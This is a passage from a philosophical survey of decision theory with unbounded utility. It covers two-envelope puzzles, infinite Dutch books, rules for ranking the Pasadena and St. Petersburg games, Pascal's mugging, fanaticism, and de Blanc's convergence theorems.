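Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give a version of his puzzle in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, published in *Mind* in 2004). Envelopes A and B contain one of the pairs ($1, $2), ($2, $4), ($4, $8) and so on. The first pair has probability 1/4, and each later pair has three quarters of the probability of the one before. A fair coin decides which sum goes into A. If A contains $1, B must contain $2. If A contains any larger sum x, B contains 2x with probability 3/7 and x/2 with probability 4/7,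 which averages 8x/7. So whatever one envelope contains, the other is worth more on average. This is possible only because the expected contents of each envelope are infinite, like the expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game.

An agent who values money linearly can lose money for certain here in just two decisions. First, someone tells her how much A contains, say $4, and offers to pay her B minus A for a fee of one cent. (If B contains less than A, she pays the difference.) Her expected gain is about 57 cents, so she accepts. She then forgets how much A contains but remembers her choice. Next, someone tells her how much B contains, say $8, and offers to pay her A minus B for another cent. Her expected gain is about $1.14, so she accepts again. The two payments cancel, and she has lost two cents in fees.

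In each round, she faces a gamble with only two possible results, so refusing to rank lotteries with infinite expectations, as Wakker's agent does, doesn't protect her. Only the distribution that describes her beliefs about the sums in the envelopes has an infinite expectation, and she is never offered that distribution as a gamble. Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a version without forgetting, in which two friends share their winnings. Each learns the contents of one envelope in a separate room and pays the cent, so together they lose two cents, although they have no conflict of interest.

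Not everyone connects the two paradoxes as Broome does. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue that the two-envelope paradox is not another St. Petersburg paradox. They dissolve it by separating conditional from unconditional expectations, and see no need to ban infinite expectations. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, finds three kinds of fault in the arguments for switching: formal mistakes such as equivocation, neglect of uncertainty about a unit of measurement, and invalid decision rules. Broome's version seems to have the third fault. Its arithmetic is correct, so the step to question is the one from "B is better whatever A contains" to "B is better", which applies the Countable Sure Thing Principle. If that step is invalid, so is the principle, and anyone who rejects the principle for this reason has to accept agents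 like Lin.

### McGee's infinite Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed one for agents with unbounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues present it as a series of bets on a fair coin tossed until it lands tails. Each bet covers only certain tosses and is void if the first tail comes on any other toss.

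| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 on toss 1 | $9 on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 on toss 2 | $21 on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 on toss 3 | $45 on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Each later loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, and each later gain is twice the previous gain plus $3. Each bet has a positive expected gain, and the expected gains add up to $2. But an agent who takes all the bets loses $1 whatever happens. For example, if the first tail comes on toss 2, she wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3.

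To see what happens to the $2, suppose the agent takes only the first k bets. She loses $1 if the first tail comes before toss k, wins 3 × (2ᵏ − 1) dollars if it comes on toss k, and breaks even otherwise. Her expected gain is 2 − 1/2ᵏ dollars, all of it from the 1 in 2ᵏ chance of winning the prize. Each new bet replaces this chance with a smaller chance of a larger prize, so taking all the bets leaves her no chance of a prize.

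An agent with bounded utility would eventually stop betting. Once the utility of the prizes is close to its upper bound, the next bet would replace her chance of one prize with half that chance of a prize she values only slightly more, so she declines it. But an agent who values money linearly finds every bet favourable, even if she ranks only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes.

### Infinitely many offers

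Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to require bounded utility, and they reply to McGee with an example that involves no utilities or probabilities. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She most wants to stay, and otherwise wants as much apple as possible. Whatever other pieces she takes, she does better by taking piece 1 as well, since one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but it would be absurd for rationality to require her to take them all. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude: "In infinite cases, rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options."

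If Eve makes all her choices at once, she should compare whole sets of pieces. No set is best, because she can always improve a finite set by adding a piece. McGee's bets work the same way. Taking the first ten is worth about $1.999, taking any larger finite number is worth slightly more, and taking all of them is worth −$1. So the agent should take some finite number and ignore the argument for taking each bet considered separately, because favourable bets are guaranteed to make a favourable package only when there are finitely many of them.

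A commenter in the online discussion *Trust in Bayes* objects that someone who accepts this reply no longer chooses by expected utility. The objection seems wrong for choices made all at once, because the agent can still compare whole packages of bets by their expected value. It is stronger when the bets come one at a time. Arntzenius and colleagues say that an agent should accept every bet if she can't commit herself to stopping and her present choice doesn't influence her later ones. She then loses $1 for certain, but they insist that she has been rational throughout and loses only because she can't bind herself to a plan.

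The point about infinite packages is a convincing reply to McGee, but it doesn't excuse violations of ordinary Independence, which can lead to sure losses with finitely many options. It doesn't help Lin either, because she has only three plans, and nothing dominates one of them, staying at home. It also doesn't answer Seidenfeld and colleagues, whose agent makes only two swaps.

### Would the same excuses cover violations of Independence?

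Lin's remaining point is about binding, which Russell and Isaacs observe has nothing to do with infinity. An example based on Allais's choices shows why. Suppose someone prefers a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000, but prefers a sure $500,000 to a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. This violates ordinary Independence, because each option in the first pair is an 11% chance of the corresponding option in the second.

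Suppose this person has an 11% chance of $500,000. For $1, she can buy the right to exchange the $500,000, if she wins it, for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. Paying and then exchanging would give her a 10% chance of $2.5 million, which she prefers to what she has, so she pays. But if she wins, she prefers to keep the $500,000. Whether or not she wins, she is $1 poorer than if she had refused the offer. Her case has the same structure as Lin's trip to Long Beach, but with only three possible prizes. If Lin is rational but unable to bind herself, so is this person, and the fact that she loses a dollar is not an argument for Independence.

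Philosophers such as Sarah Moss and Brian Hedden have defended time-slice rationality, the view that rationality applies to each moment separately and sets no standards for a sequence of choices. On this view, Lin before the trip and Lin on the doorstep are like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who each act rationally but together get a bad result. This is another excuse for Lin, and it applies equally to the person in the Allais example.

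Russell and Isaacs also doubt that the argument against Lin has to depend on standards that apply across time. They think what matters is which plans she endorses, whatever she later does. The case of the informed friend supports them, because at a single moment before the trip, Lin already prefers a fixed plan to the advice of someone who shares her values and knows more than she does.

Lin could also be resolute, choosing a plan at the start and carrying it out even when it no longer looks best. She would then trade her ticket for $116 on the doorstep and avoid the dominated plan. But at that moment she values the ticket above every finite sum, so she would be acting against her preferences. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, since decision theory would then guide only the initial choice of a plan. Resoluteness would also solve the problem for the person in the Allais example,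 who could resolve to exchange her prize. So anyone who accepts this answer for Lin must give up the corresponding argument for Independence.

Russell and Isaacs therefore address their argument to people who accept ordinary expected utility theory because of arguments about dominated plans and the value of information. Those people have nearly the same reasons to reject Lin's preferences. Lara Buchak and others reject the sure-thing principle even for finitely many events, and Lin's troubles give them no new reason to accept it.

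Even so, Russell and Isaacs aren't sure that the Countable Sure Thing Principle is right. Arntzenius and colleagues describe Methuselah, who says that however small the positive chance of living extra years, he prefers it to a sure dollar if the years are numerous enough. His preferences seem coherent. But if he values no finite lifespan infinitely more than a dollar, someone could use these preferences to construct a lottery over finite lifespans that he would prefer to any finite lifespan. He would then follow dominated plans and pay to avoid information, as Lin does. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences acceptable but these consequences troubling, and say they don't know what to think.

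## Can lotteries without a finite expectation be ranked by another rule?

A St. Petersburg ticket plus one dollar is better than the ticket alone, but both have an infinite expected payoff, so comparing expectations doesn't rank one above the other. Philosophers have proposed several rules that do, but each has a drawback. As an earlier section showed, any rule that ranks the ticket above each of its possible prizes violates Countable Independence, and most of these rules have other drawbacks too. The examples below assume that utility is linear in money.

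### The Pasadena game

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a harder case in 2004. In their Pasadena game, the player again tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n and n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars. If n is even, the player loses 2ⁿ/n dollars. The first five results are +$2, −$2, +$2.67, −$4 and +$6.40. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series

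1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms sum to ln 2, or about 69 cents. But if two losses follow each gain, the same terms become

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

and the sum is half as large, about 35 cents. With three gains for every loss, it is about $1.24. By a theorem of Bernhard Riemann, some order gives any sum we like, including +∞ and −∞. This is possible because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, which also means that the expectation is undefined.

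The Pasadena game doesn't single out one order for adding the terms of its expectation, not even the order of the tosses. Nover and Hájek imagine that the payoff for each toss is on a separate card, and that someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, which leaves the game unchanged. Some games are still easy to compare. For example, the Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game in every outcome, so it is obviously better, although its expectation is undefined too.

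### Expected differences

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008) handles both of the easy comparisons. We calculate how much more one option pays than the other in each state of the world, then take the expectation of this difference. The ticket plus a dollar always pays $1 more than the ticket alone, so its relative expectation is 1. The same is true of Altadena compared with Pasadena.

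The theory can also rank one game above another that sometimes pays more. Suppose a game pays $1 more than the St. Petersburg game if it ends on any toss except the hundredth, and $1 less if it ends on the hundredth. The expected difference is 1 − 1/2⁹⁹, so this game is better. Adding the same remote chance of a St. Petersburg ticket to both an apple and a pear no longer prevents a choice between them, because the chance cancels out.

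But many differences have no expectation. If two St. Petersburg tickets depend on separate coins, the difference between their payoffs has infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so the theory can't rank one such ticket above another that pays a dollar less. It also can't compare the Pasadena game with a sure 50 cents, since subtracting 50 cents from every payoff leaves the expectation undefined. The theory therefore violates completeness as well as Countable Independence.

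Martin Peterson found another gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Two games pay the usual St. Petersburg prizes and sometimes a bonus, a ticket to a new St. Petersburg game. The Leningradskij game pays the bonus if the first head comes on toss 2, and the Leningrad game pays it if the first head comes on toss 3. Leningradskij seems better because its bonus is twice as likely, but the expected difference is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. McCutcheon (2021), in *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, amends a later version of the theory by Colyvan and Hájek so that it extends expected utility theory without changing any of its verdicts.

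Paul Bartha's relative utilities are a way to measure preferences among such lotteries. The utility of x relative to y, from a base point z, is

(u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z)).

For example, the value of $10 relative to $20, with $0 as the base, is 0.5. If the options are lotteries with no finite utility, we can find the probability p at which x is as good as a gamble that gives y with probability p and z otherwise. Let z be a St. Petersburg ticket, x the ticket plus $1 and y the ticket plus $2, all decided by the same coin tosses. By Colyvan's rule, p is 1/2, so on a finite scale z is at 0, x at 1/2 and y at 1.

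This method starts from the agent's preferences among such mixtures, so its ranking is complete only if those preferences are. For example, it can't settle whether the Pasadena game is better than 50 cents for someone who has no view about it. The scale can also give two options the same score when the agent prefers one of them. For an agent who prefers the ticket plus $1 to the ticket, any chance short of certainty of getting the ticket plus $1 is worse than the ticket for certain. Both options therefore score 1 when measured against the ticket, with nothing as the base. Such an agent violates the Archimedean axiom and Countable Independence.

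### Averages over many plays

Kenny Easwaran's proposal, also from 2008, does give the Pasadena game a price, using the weak law of large numbers. If we fix a large enough number of plays in advance, the average payoff per play is almost certain to be very close to ln 2. Easwaran calls this number the game's weak expectation and takes it to be the fair price.

The number of plays must be fixed in advance, because a player who can decide after each play whether to continue can almost certainly secure any profit she likes, whatever the price per play. With an ordinary finite expectation, the running average converges, but the Pasadena average keeps making rare large swings, and she can stop after one in her favor.

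Weak expectation can't rank the St. Petersburg ticket against the same ticket plus $1, because the average payoff of each tends to grow without limit as the number of plays rises. Other games have no weak expectation at all. Bartha's Arroyo game pays +$2, −$3, +$4, −$5 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the Pasadena series. But the chance of a gain or loss larger than t dollars is about 1/t, so the largest in a million plays is typically around a million dollars, which alone moves the average by about a dollar. The largest gain or loss grows in proportion to the number of plays, so the average doesn't settle. In the Pasadena game, large gains and losses become rare slightly faster as their size increases, so the average does settle.

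Weak expectation depends only on the chances of each payoff, so it treats lotteries with the same distribution alike. It violates completeness, and the Pasadena game shows that it also violates Countable Independence. Suppose the tosses are divided into groups of one losing toss and three winning tosses. The first group is tosses 1, 2, 3 and 5, the second is tosses 4, 7, 9 and 11, the third is tosses 6, 13, 15 and 17, and so on. A friend tells the player which group contains the first head. The expected payoff is $1.14 given the first group, $1.30 given the second, and above $1 given any other. By Countable Independence, the game must be better than a sure $1, but its weak expectation is 69 cents.

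Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne's *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value* (2016) combines the two approaches and compares options by the weak expectation of the difference between them. For example, neither approach alone can compare a St. Petersburg ticket plus a Pasadena game with the same ticket plus 50 cents. The difference is the Pasadena game minus 50 cents, which has a weak expectation of about 19 cents, so the first option is better.

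### Equal chances, unequal values

Comparing options state by state can conflict with the idea that only the chances of outcomes matter. Suppose two tickets depend on the same series of tosses. Ticket F is an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket, and ticket S is the same except that counting starts at the second toss. If S pays $8, then F pays $2 if the first toss was heads and $16 if it was tails, an average of $9. Whatever S pays, F pays $1 more on average, even though both tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances.

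According to Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023), Lauwers and Vallentyne deny that F and S are equally good. Goodsell examines a general principle that leads to such denials, which he calls Addition Invariance and which builds on the work of Seidenfeld and colleagues. Under this principle, X is at least as good as Y if and only if gaining X and losing Y is at least as good as no change. Its attractive consequences include Savage's sure-thing principle for two events, and Colyvan's rule whenever the difference between two options has finitely many possible values. But the argument about tickets Z, X₁ and X₂ in the previous section shows that the principle is incompatible with treating lotteries with the same distribution as equally good.

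Goodsell thinks we should reject the principle, partly because it requires us to know what would have happened if we had chosen differently. Suppose I can take a ticket on a series of fair coin tosses, or the same ticket with the first toss replaced by the toss of a spare fair coin. If the spare coin would have landed as the original did, the difference between the tickets' payoffs is zero. If it would have landed independently, the difference has no expectation. Nobody knows which is true, and it is hard to see why it should matter.

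He also considers an agent who is equally likely to choose either of two tickets with the same distribution, whatever the coins do. Learning which one she chose tells us nothing about how good the result will be. If one ticket is still better, then either learning that she chose it is better news than learning that she chose the other, which seems bizarre, or the better choice is not better news, even though the choice is unrelated to the coins. I don't see a good reply to this, so the remaining rules rank lotteries only by their distributions.

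### Stochastic dominance as the only rule

First-order stochastic dominance ranks a ticket plus $1 above a ticket even if they use different coins, and it ranks Altadena above Pasadena. It also ranks Peterson's Moscow game above St. Petersburg. The Moscow game has the same prizes, but the coin lands heads with probability only 0.4, so long runs are more likely. Small changes can break the ranking, however. If the Moscow game pays $1 instead of $2 when the first toss lands heads, St. Petersburg has a better chance of paying at least $2, so neither game dominates. (The Stanford Encyclopedia takes the dollar away on toss 100 instead, but the Moscow game still dominates then, because it is far more likely to go beyond toss 100 than the other game is to reach it.)

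Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* defends stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice, on which an option is irrational only if another option dominates it. This seems far too permissive, since neither a 10% chance of $1 million nor a sure $1 dominates the other. Tarsney replies that an agent who cares about the total amount of value in the world should compare the totals her options would lead to. She is very uncertain about that total whatever she does, and this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another even when neither dominates on its own payoffs.

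Suppose, for example, that the background value has a probability of ½e^(−x/1000) of being more than x units above its middle value, and the same probability of being more than x units below it. One option adds 1 unit for sure, and the other has a 1.1% chance of adding 100 units. The sure gain makes the difference in reaching a given level of total value only if the background falls short of that level by at most 1 unit. The gamble makes the difference only if it succeeds and the background falls short by at most 100 units. Whatever the level, a shortfall of at most 100 units is at least 95 times as likely as a shortfall of at most 1 unit. Since 1.1% of 95 is more than 1, the gamble gives a better chance than the sure gain of reaching any given level.

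A gamble that pays with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 never dominates the sure unit, however large its prize. This is because the background is only about 1,000 times as likely to fall short of a given low level at all as to fall short of it by at most 1 unit.

With the same background, a St. Petersburg ticket dominates a sure 10 units but not a sure 11. The agent may therefore refuse to pay more than about 10 units for it, which seems sensible. But she may also pay far more, because no sure gain dominates the ticket. The ticket always gives a better chance of extremely high totals. The Pasadena game gives higher chances of both extremely good and extremely bad totals than any sure sum, so with this background neither dominates the other.

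Of the three conditions, this theory gives up only completeness. Lotteries with the same distribution remain equally good, and Countable Independence holds, because if every component of a mixture gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level, so does the mixture. The earlier proofs that Countable Independence rules out unbounded utility don't apply, because they assume that for some sequence of ever better outcomes, the agent always prefers a risky chance of the next outcome to getting the current one for certain. Dominance alone doesn't require this preference.

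### A complete ranking with unbounded utility

Goodsell keeps completeness and gives up Countable Independence. His theory appears in the dissertation and in *Decision theory unbound* (2024). It assumes that:

- the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of every lottery over the outcomes;
- Savage's sure-thing principle holds for two events;
- every real number is the utility of some outcome, and every outcome has a real-valued utility;
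- preferences respect stochastic dominance.

These axioms imply Independence, and they imply expected utility for simple lotteries. They don't assign a real number to every lottery, since the St. Petersburg ticket is better than any sure sum.

They do rule out the Countable Sure Thing Principle, as tickets F and S show. That principle makes F better, while stochastic dominance makes the two equally good. Goodsell shows that the conflict remains even if we assume only that simple lotteries with the same distribution are equally good, and not infinite ones. Goodsell adds a ticket N on a separate coin and divides the possibilities by the toss on which the longer of the two games F and N ended. Given that this was toss 5, say, each ticket has only five possible prizes, and both have the same chances of each, so they are equally good. The Countable Sure Thing Principle then makes F and N equally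 good overall. The same argument makes S and N equally good, so F can't be better than S.

Goodsell caps the payoffs to prove that his axioms are consistent. For each cap t, he replaces payoffs above t with t and payoffs below −t with −t, then calculates the expected payoff. Lottery P ranks above lottery Q if P's capped expectation is higher for every large enough t. With a cap of $1,024, the St. Petersburg ticket has a capped expectation of $11, and the ticket plus $1 has one of almost $12. For the Pasadena game, the capped expectations converge to ln 2 as t grows.

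This ranking satisfies every axiom except completeness. For example, suppose a game pays −$2, +$4, −$8, +$16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. As the cap rises, the game's capped expectation keeps moving between about −33 and −67 cents, so the ranking doesn't compare it with a sure loss of 50 cents. To fill such gaps, Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, which is a consistent way of choosing which sets of caps count when different caps give different results. The proof that a suitable ultrafilter exists relies on a form of the axiom of choice and gives no formula for the resulting ranking.

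### What the axioms settle

The axioms settle Peterson's comparison. Leningradskij and Leningrad differ only if the first head comes on toss 2 or 3, so by Independence we can ignore everything else. Given one of these two tosses, toss 2 has probability 2/3 and toss 3 has probability 1/3. We can then line up the possible payoffs of the two games by probability:

| Probability | Leningradskij | Leningrad |
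|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | $6 | $4 |
| 1/3 | $8 | $4 |
| 1/6 | $8 | $10 |
| 1/12 | $12 | $12 |
| 1/24 | $20 | $16 |
| 1/48 | $36 | $24 |

From the fourth row on, Leningradskij never pays less than Leningrad. The first three rows contribute $6 to Leningradskij's expected payoff and $4.33 to Leningrad's. These rows are simple lotteries, so the agent ranks them by expected utility, and Independence and stochastic dominance then imply that Leningradskij is better overall. Neither Colyvan's theory nor stochastic dominance alone gives this result.

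But Goodsell proves that the axioms don't imply expected utility theory, even for lotteries with finite expectations. For example, a lottery that pays n dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ for each positive integer n has an expected payoff of $2. Its capped expectation is always below $2, so his first ranking places it below a sure $2.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose we add to each capped expectation the bonus that led an agent in an earlier section to value this lottery at $12. The bonus is zero for simple lotteries and never penalises a better chance of a large prize, so the ranking still satisfies every axiom, but it places this lottery above a sure $11. Goodsell accepts that expected utility theory needs a separate argument here, and he doubts there is a good one, because the most natural argument would use the Countable Sure Thing Principle. His theory therefore weakens the case for some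 of the verdicts that defenders of unbounded utility wanted to keep. This problem arises only for lotteries with unlimited payoffs, since stochastic dominance bounds the others between simple lotteries.

### Symmetry

Goodsell considers three further principles. Adding the same amount to every payoff of two lotteries shouldn't change which is better, nor should multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. Multiplying every payoff by −1 should reverse the ranking. None of these principles follows from his axioms, but all three together are consistent with them.

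Together they determine the value of the game A, which pays −$2, +$4, −$8, +$16 and so on. With probability 1/2, A pays −$2. Otherwise, it is equivalent to playing A with every payoff multiplied by −2. Suppose A is better than a sure loss of 50 cents. Multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking, so −2 times A is worse than a sure gain of $1. A is then worse than a coin toss between −$2 and +$1, which is worth −50 cents. This contradicts the assumption, and assuming that A is worse than a sure loss of 50 cents also leads to a contradiction. Since the ranking is complete, A must be exactly as good as losing 50 cents.

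Goodsell shows that the same principles make the Pasadena game exactly as good as ln 2 dollars, which agrees with Easwaran. They also imply that a St. Petersburg game in which a second coin decides whether the player wins or loses the prize is worth zero, because multiplying its payoffs by −1 leaves its distribution unchanged. Without these principles, the axioms allow this game to be better than every sum, worse than every sum or as good as any particular sum.

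A stronger principle, that every lottery is exactly as good as a coin toss between nothing and the same lottery with doubled payoffs, conflicts with stochastic dominance. A St. Petersburg ticket is a coin toss between $2 and a St. Petersburg ticket with doubled payoffs. By stochastic dominance, it is better than a coin toss between nothing and the doubled ticket, but the principle implies that they are equally good.

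Lin still makes her wasted trip to Long Beach under Goodsell's theory, because his axioms imply all the preferences that led to it. If she follows stochastic dominance alone, with no background uncertainty, she also sets out. But on the doorstep neither $116 nor her own ticket dominates the other, so she is still allowed to make the trade. She can also go home $50 poorer, since this rule doesn't require her to follow her plan.

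## Can tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate every decision?

The rules in the previous section rank lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. But a gamble with only two possible outcomes can also cause problems for an agent with unbounded utility, if one outcome is extreme enough.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. If he doesn't get it, the stranger says, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, a number far too large to write out. He is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that even a minute chance he isn't seems to make paying worthwhile. Yudkowsky says he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

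Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger meets Blaise Pascal, who values happy days of life linearly and without limit. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have powers that let him grant any finite number of happy days, and he offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) of them in return for the wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The expected gain is 100 days, and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

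### Three different problems

Pascal's wager depends on an outcome with infinite utility, which the Archimedean axiom excludes. In the St. Petersburg game only the expected utility is infinite, and an agent can avoid the problem by refusing to rank such lotteries.

Neither response helps Pascal against the mugger, who claims only "strictly finite" powers. The offer is a simple lottery with finite expected utility, so it belongs to every set of lotteries that the theorems in this report cover. If Pascal satisfies the three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and his utility is linear in happy days, he must accept.

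Pascal could still dispute the probability. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that the mugger becomes less credible as he promises more. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way at first. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance that he will return 2,000 times as much, since the mugger probably doesn't have the money.

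For this reply to work in general, the probability must fall at least as fast as the promise grows. An offer of 10^21 days would have to be at least 1,000 times less credible than an offer of 10^18 days. This is plausible for livres, because few muggers are rich. It is less plausible for magic, because anyone who can grant 10^18 happy days can probably grant 10^21.

Another reply is that the mugger might do the opposite of what he says, so the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly. If paying lowers the probability that 10^100 people die by only 10^-50, it still saves 10^50 lives in expectation.

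Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how much this would help him plan against future muggings.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the general view behind these verdicts fanaticism. It holds that for any sure good and any positive probability, some outcome is so good that that probability of getting it is better than the sure good. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on utilitarianism.net, this view implies that a tiny chance of Mega Utopia is better than Utopia for certain, if Mega Utopia is good enough.

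An agent who maximises expected utility is fanatical exactly when u has no upper bound. Give the status quo utility 0. If u has no upper bound, then for any sure good with utility v and any probability ε, some outcome has utility above v/ε, so an ε chance of it is better than the sure good. If u has a least upper bound M, some outcome has utility above M/2. A fair coin toss between any prize and the status quo has expected utility of at most M/2, so the agent prefers that outcome for certain and is not fanatical.

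*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends the view for moral choices, assuming that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it. Its main example is a donor with $2,000. Giving the money to a charity that distributes bednets will certainly prevent one death from malaria. Giving it to speculative physics research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Fanaticism implies that, even if this chance is 1 in 10^100, some finite number of blissful lives would make the research the better choice. By stochastic dominance, infinitely many would too.

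Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive, but he doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies are good evidence that people ignore some probabilities they should take into account, but weaker evidence that they should take into account a probability as small as 1 in 10^100.

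### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson gives several arguments that don't assume expected value theory. The simplest, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10^10 lives seems better. Lowering the probability by another one part in a million seems worthwhile each time if the number of lives increases enough. After about 13.8 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, then by transitivity the last is better than the certain rescue. Wilkinson accepts that one can reject a step somewhere in the sequence, and that this may seem a minor concession. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas develop the argument into a trilemma, which the next section examines.

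His next argument uses Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two lotteries by the same positive number doesn't change which is better. Suppose someone holds that a one in a million chance of saving any number of lives is never better than saving one life for certain. By Scale Independence, such a chance is also never better than preventing a single headache. This must change at some probability between one in a million and 1, say 10%. Then a 10.0001% chance of a large enough benefit is better than saving one life, while a 9.9999% chance of saving everyone who will ever live is no better than preventing a headache. So those who reject fanaticism must either accept this extreme sensitivity to small differences in probability or reject Scale Independence, as agents with bounded utility do.

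The third argument adapts Derek Parfit's objection to a theory of population ethics that makes whether we should have children depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Let one unit be the value of saving a life. Suppose you think the total value of the lives in ancient Egypt has a probability of ½e^(−x/2,000,000) of being more than x units above its median, and the same probability of being more than x units below it. By the previous section's reasoning about background uncertainty, a one in a million chance of saving 3 million lives then stochastically dominates saving one life for certain. This is because, for any given total value, the value of the rest of the world is more than 1.5 million times as likely to fall short of it by at most 3 million units as by at most one unit.

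Someone who rejects a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives must therefore accept it when they are uncertain enough about ancient Egypt, even though they cannot affect what happened there. Wilkinson thinks it is absurd for the choice between two charities to depend on Egyptology.

His last argument, the Indology Objection, adds that research could resolve the uncertainty. Suppose you are uncertain about the value of the lives in the ancient Indus Valley, but would prefer the certain rescue whatever you learned about them. Then you should prefer it now, without doing the research, but stochastic dominance requires you to prefer the gamble.

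This last argument is the weakest, because fanatics face the same problem. Before the trip, for example, Lin prefers to exchange her St. Petersburg ticket, yet she will want to keep it whatever she learns about the other ticket. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that the general principle behind the Indology Objection is inconsistent with fanaticism. The Egyptology argument is harder to dismiss, although it depends on Wilkinson's assumption that the values of separate lives add up across history.

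In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) rejects anti-fanaticism, the view that an agent should never give up a sure good for a tiny enough chance of a vastly greater one. In its fully general form, this view conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences don't form a cycle, that they respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome can be made better or worse. The conflict doesn't show that fanaticism is true, because an agent may have incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

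Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, claims that even people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly act as fanatics. The claim depends on how one weighs competing theories. If a theory's weight is its probability multiplied by the stakes it assigns, fanatical theories easily outweigh the others, but someone who rejects fanaticism has no reason to weigh theories that way.

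### Short descriptions of enormous numbers

Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with an artificial agent that assigns probabilities by a formal rule. The best-known such rule is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor that treats every hypothesis as a computer program. The prior probability of a hypothesis is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the probability.

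The rule doesn't count a program's running time or memory use, and a short program can describe an enormous number. Yudkowsky writes such numbers in Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, repeats this process 3^^^3 times, but a program of a few lines can define it.

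Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a world in which the mugger has his powers and 3^^^^3 lives depend on whether he gets five dollars. The prior probability of this world is then about 10^(−301). Multiplying 3^^^^3 by 10^(−301) makes no noticeable difference to its size.

The problem comes from the few large numbers that have short descriptions. A typical number N with a million binary digits has no description much shorter than a million bits, so its prior probability is about 1/N or less. Using a different prior of the same general kind doesn't help, because a theorem of the mathematician Peter de Blanc shows that there are always numbers whose descriptions are short enough.

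### De Blanc's theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that chooses a whole number as input to an unknown environment, which returns a whole number as output. The agent has already tested finitely many inputs. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the tests.
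- A computable rule gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each of these functions, based on the number of any program that computes it. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The absolute value of the utility of an output is at least as great as that of some unbounded computable function of the output.

For every input the agent has not yet tested, the sum that defines expected utility then fails to converge.

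The proof uses a function B that grows faster than any computable function. Given a numbering of all computer programs and an untested input k, B(n) is the largest output that any of the first n programs gives on k, ignoring programs that never stop.

Suppose B eventually stayed below some computable function. Adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can refer to its own number, so we could write a program, numbered p, that outputs F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as the output of program p, so B(p) would be at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere. Every computable function therefore falls below B infinitely often.

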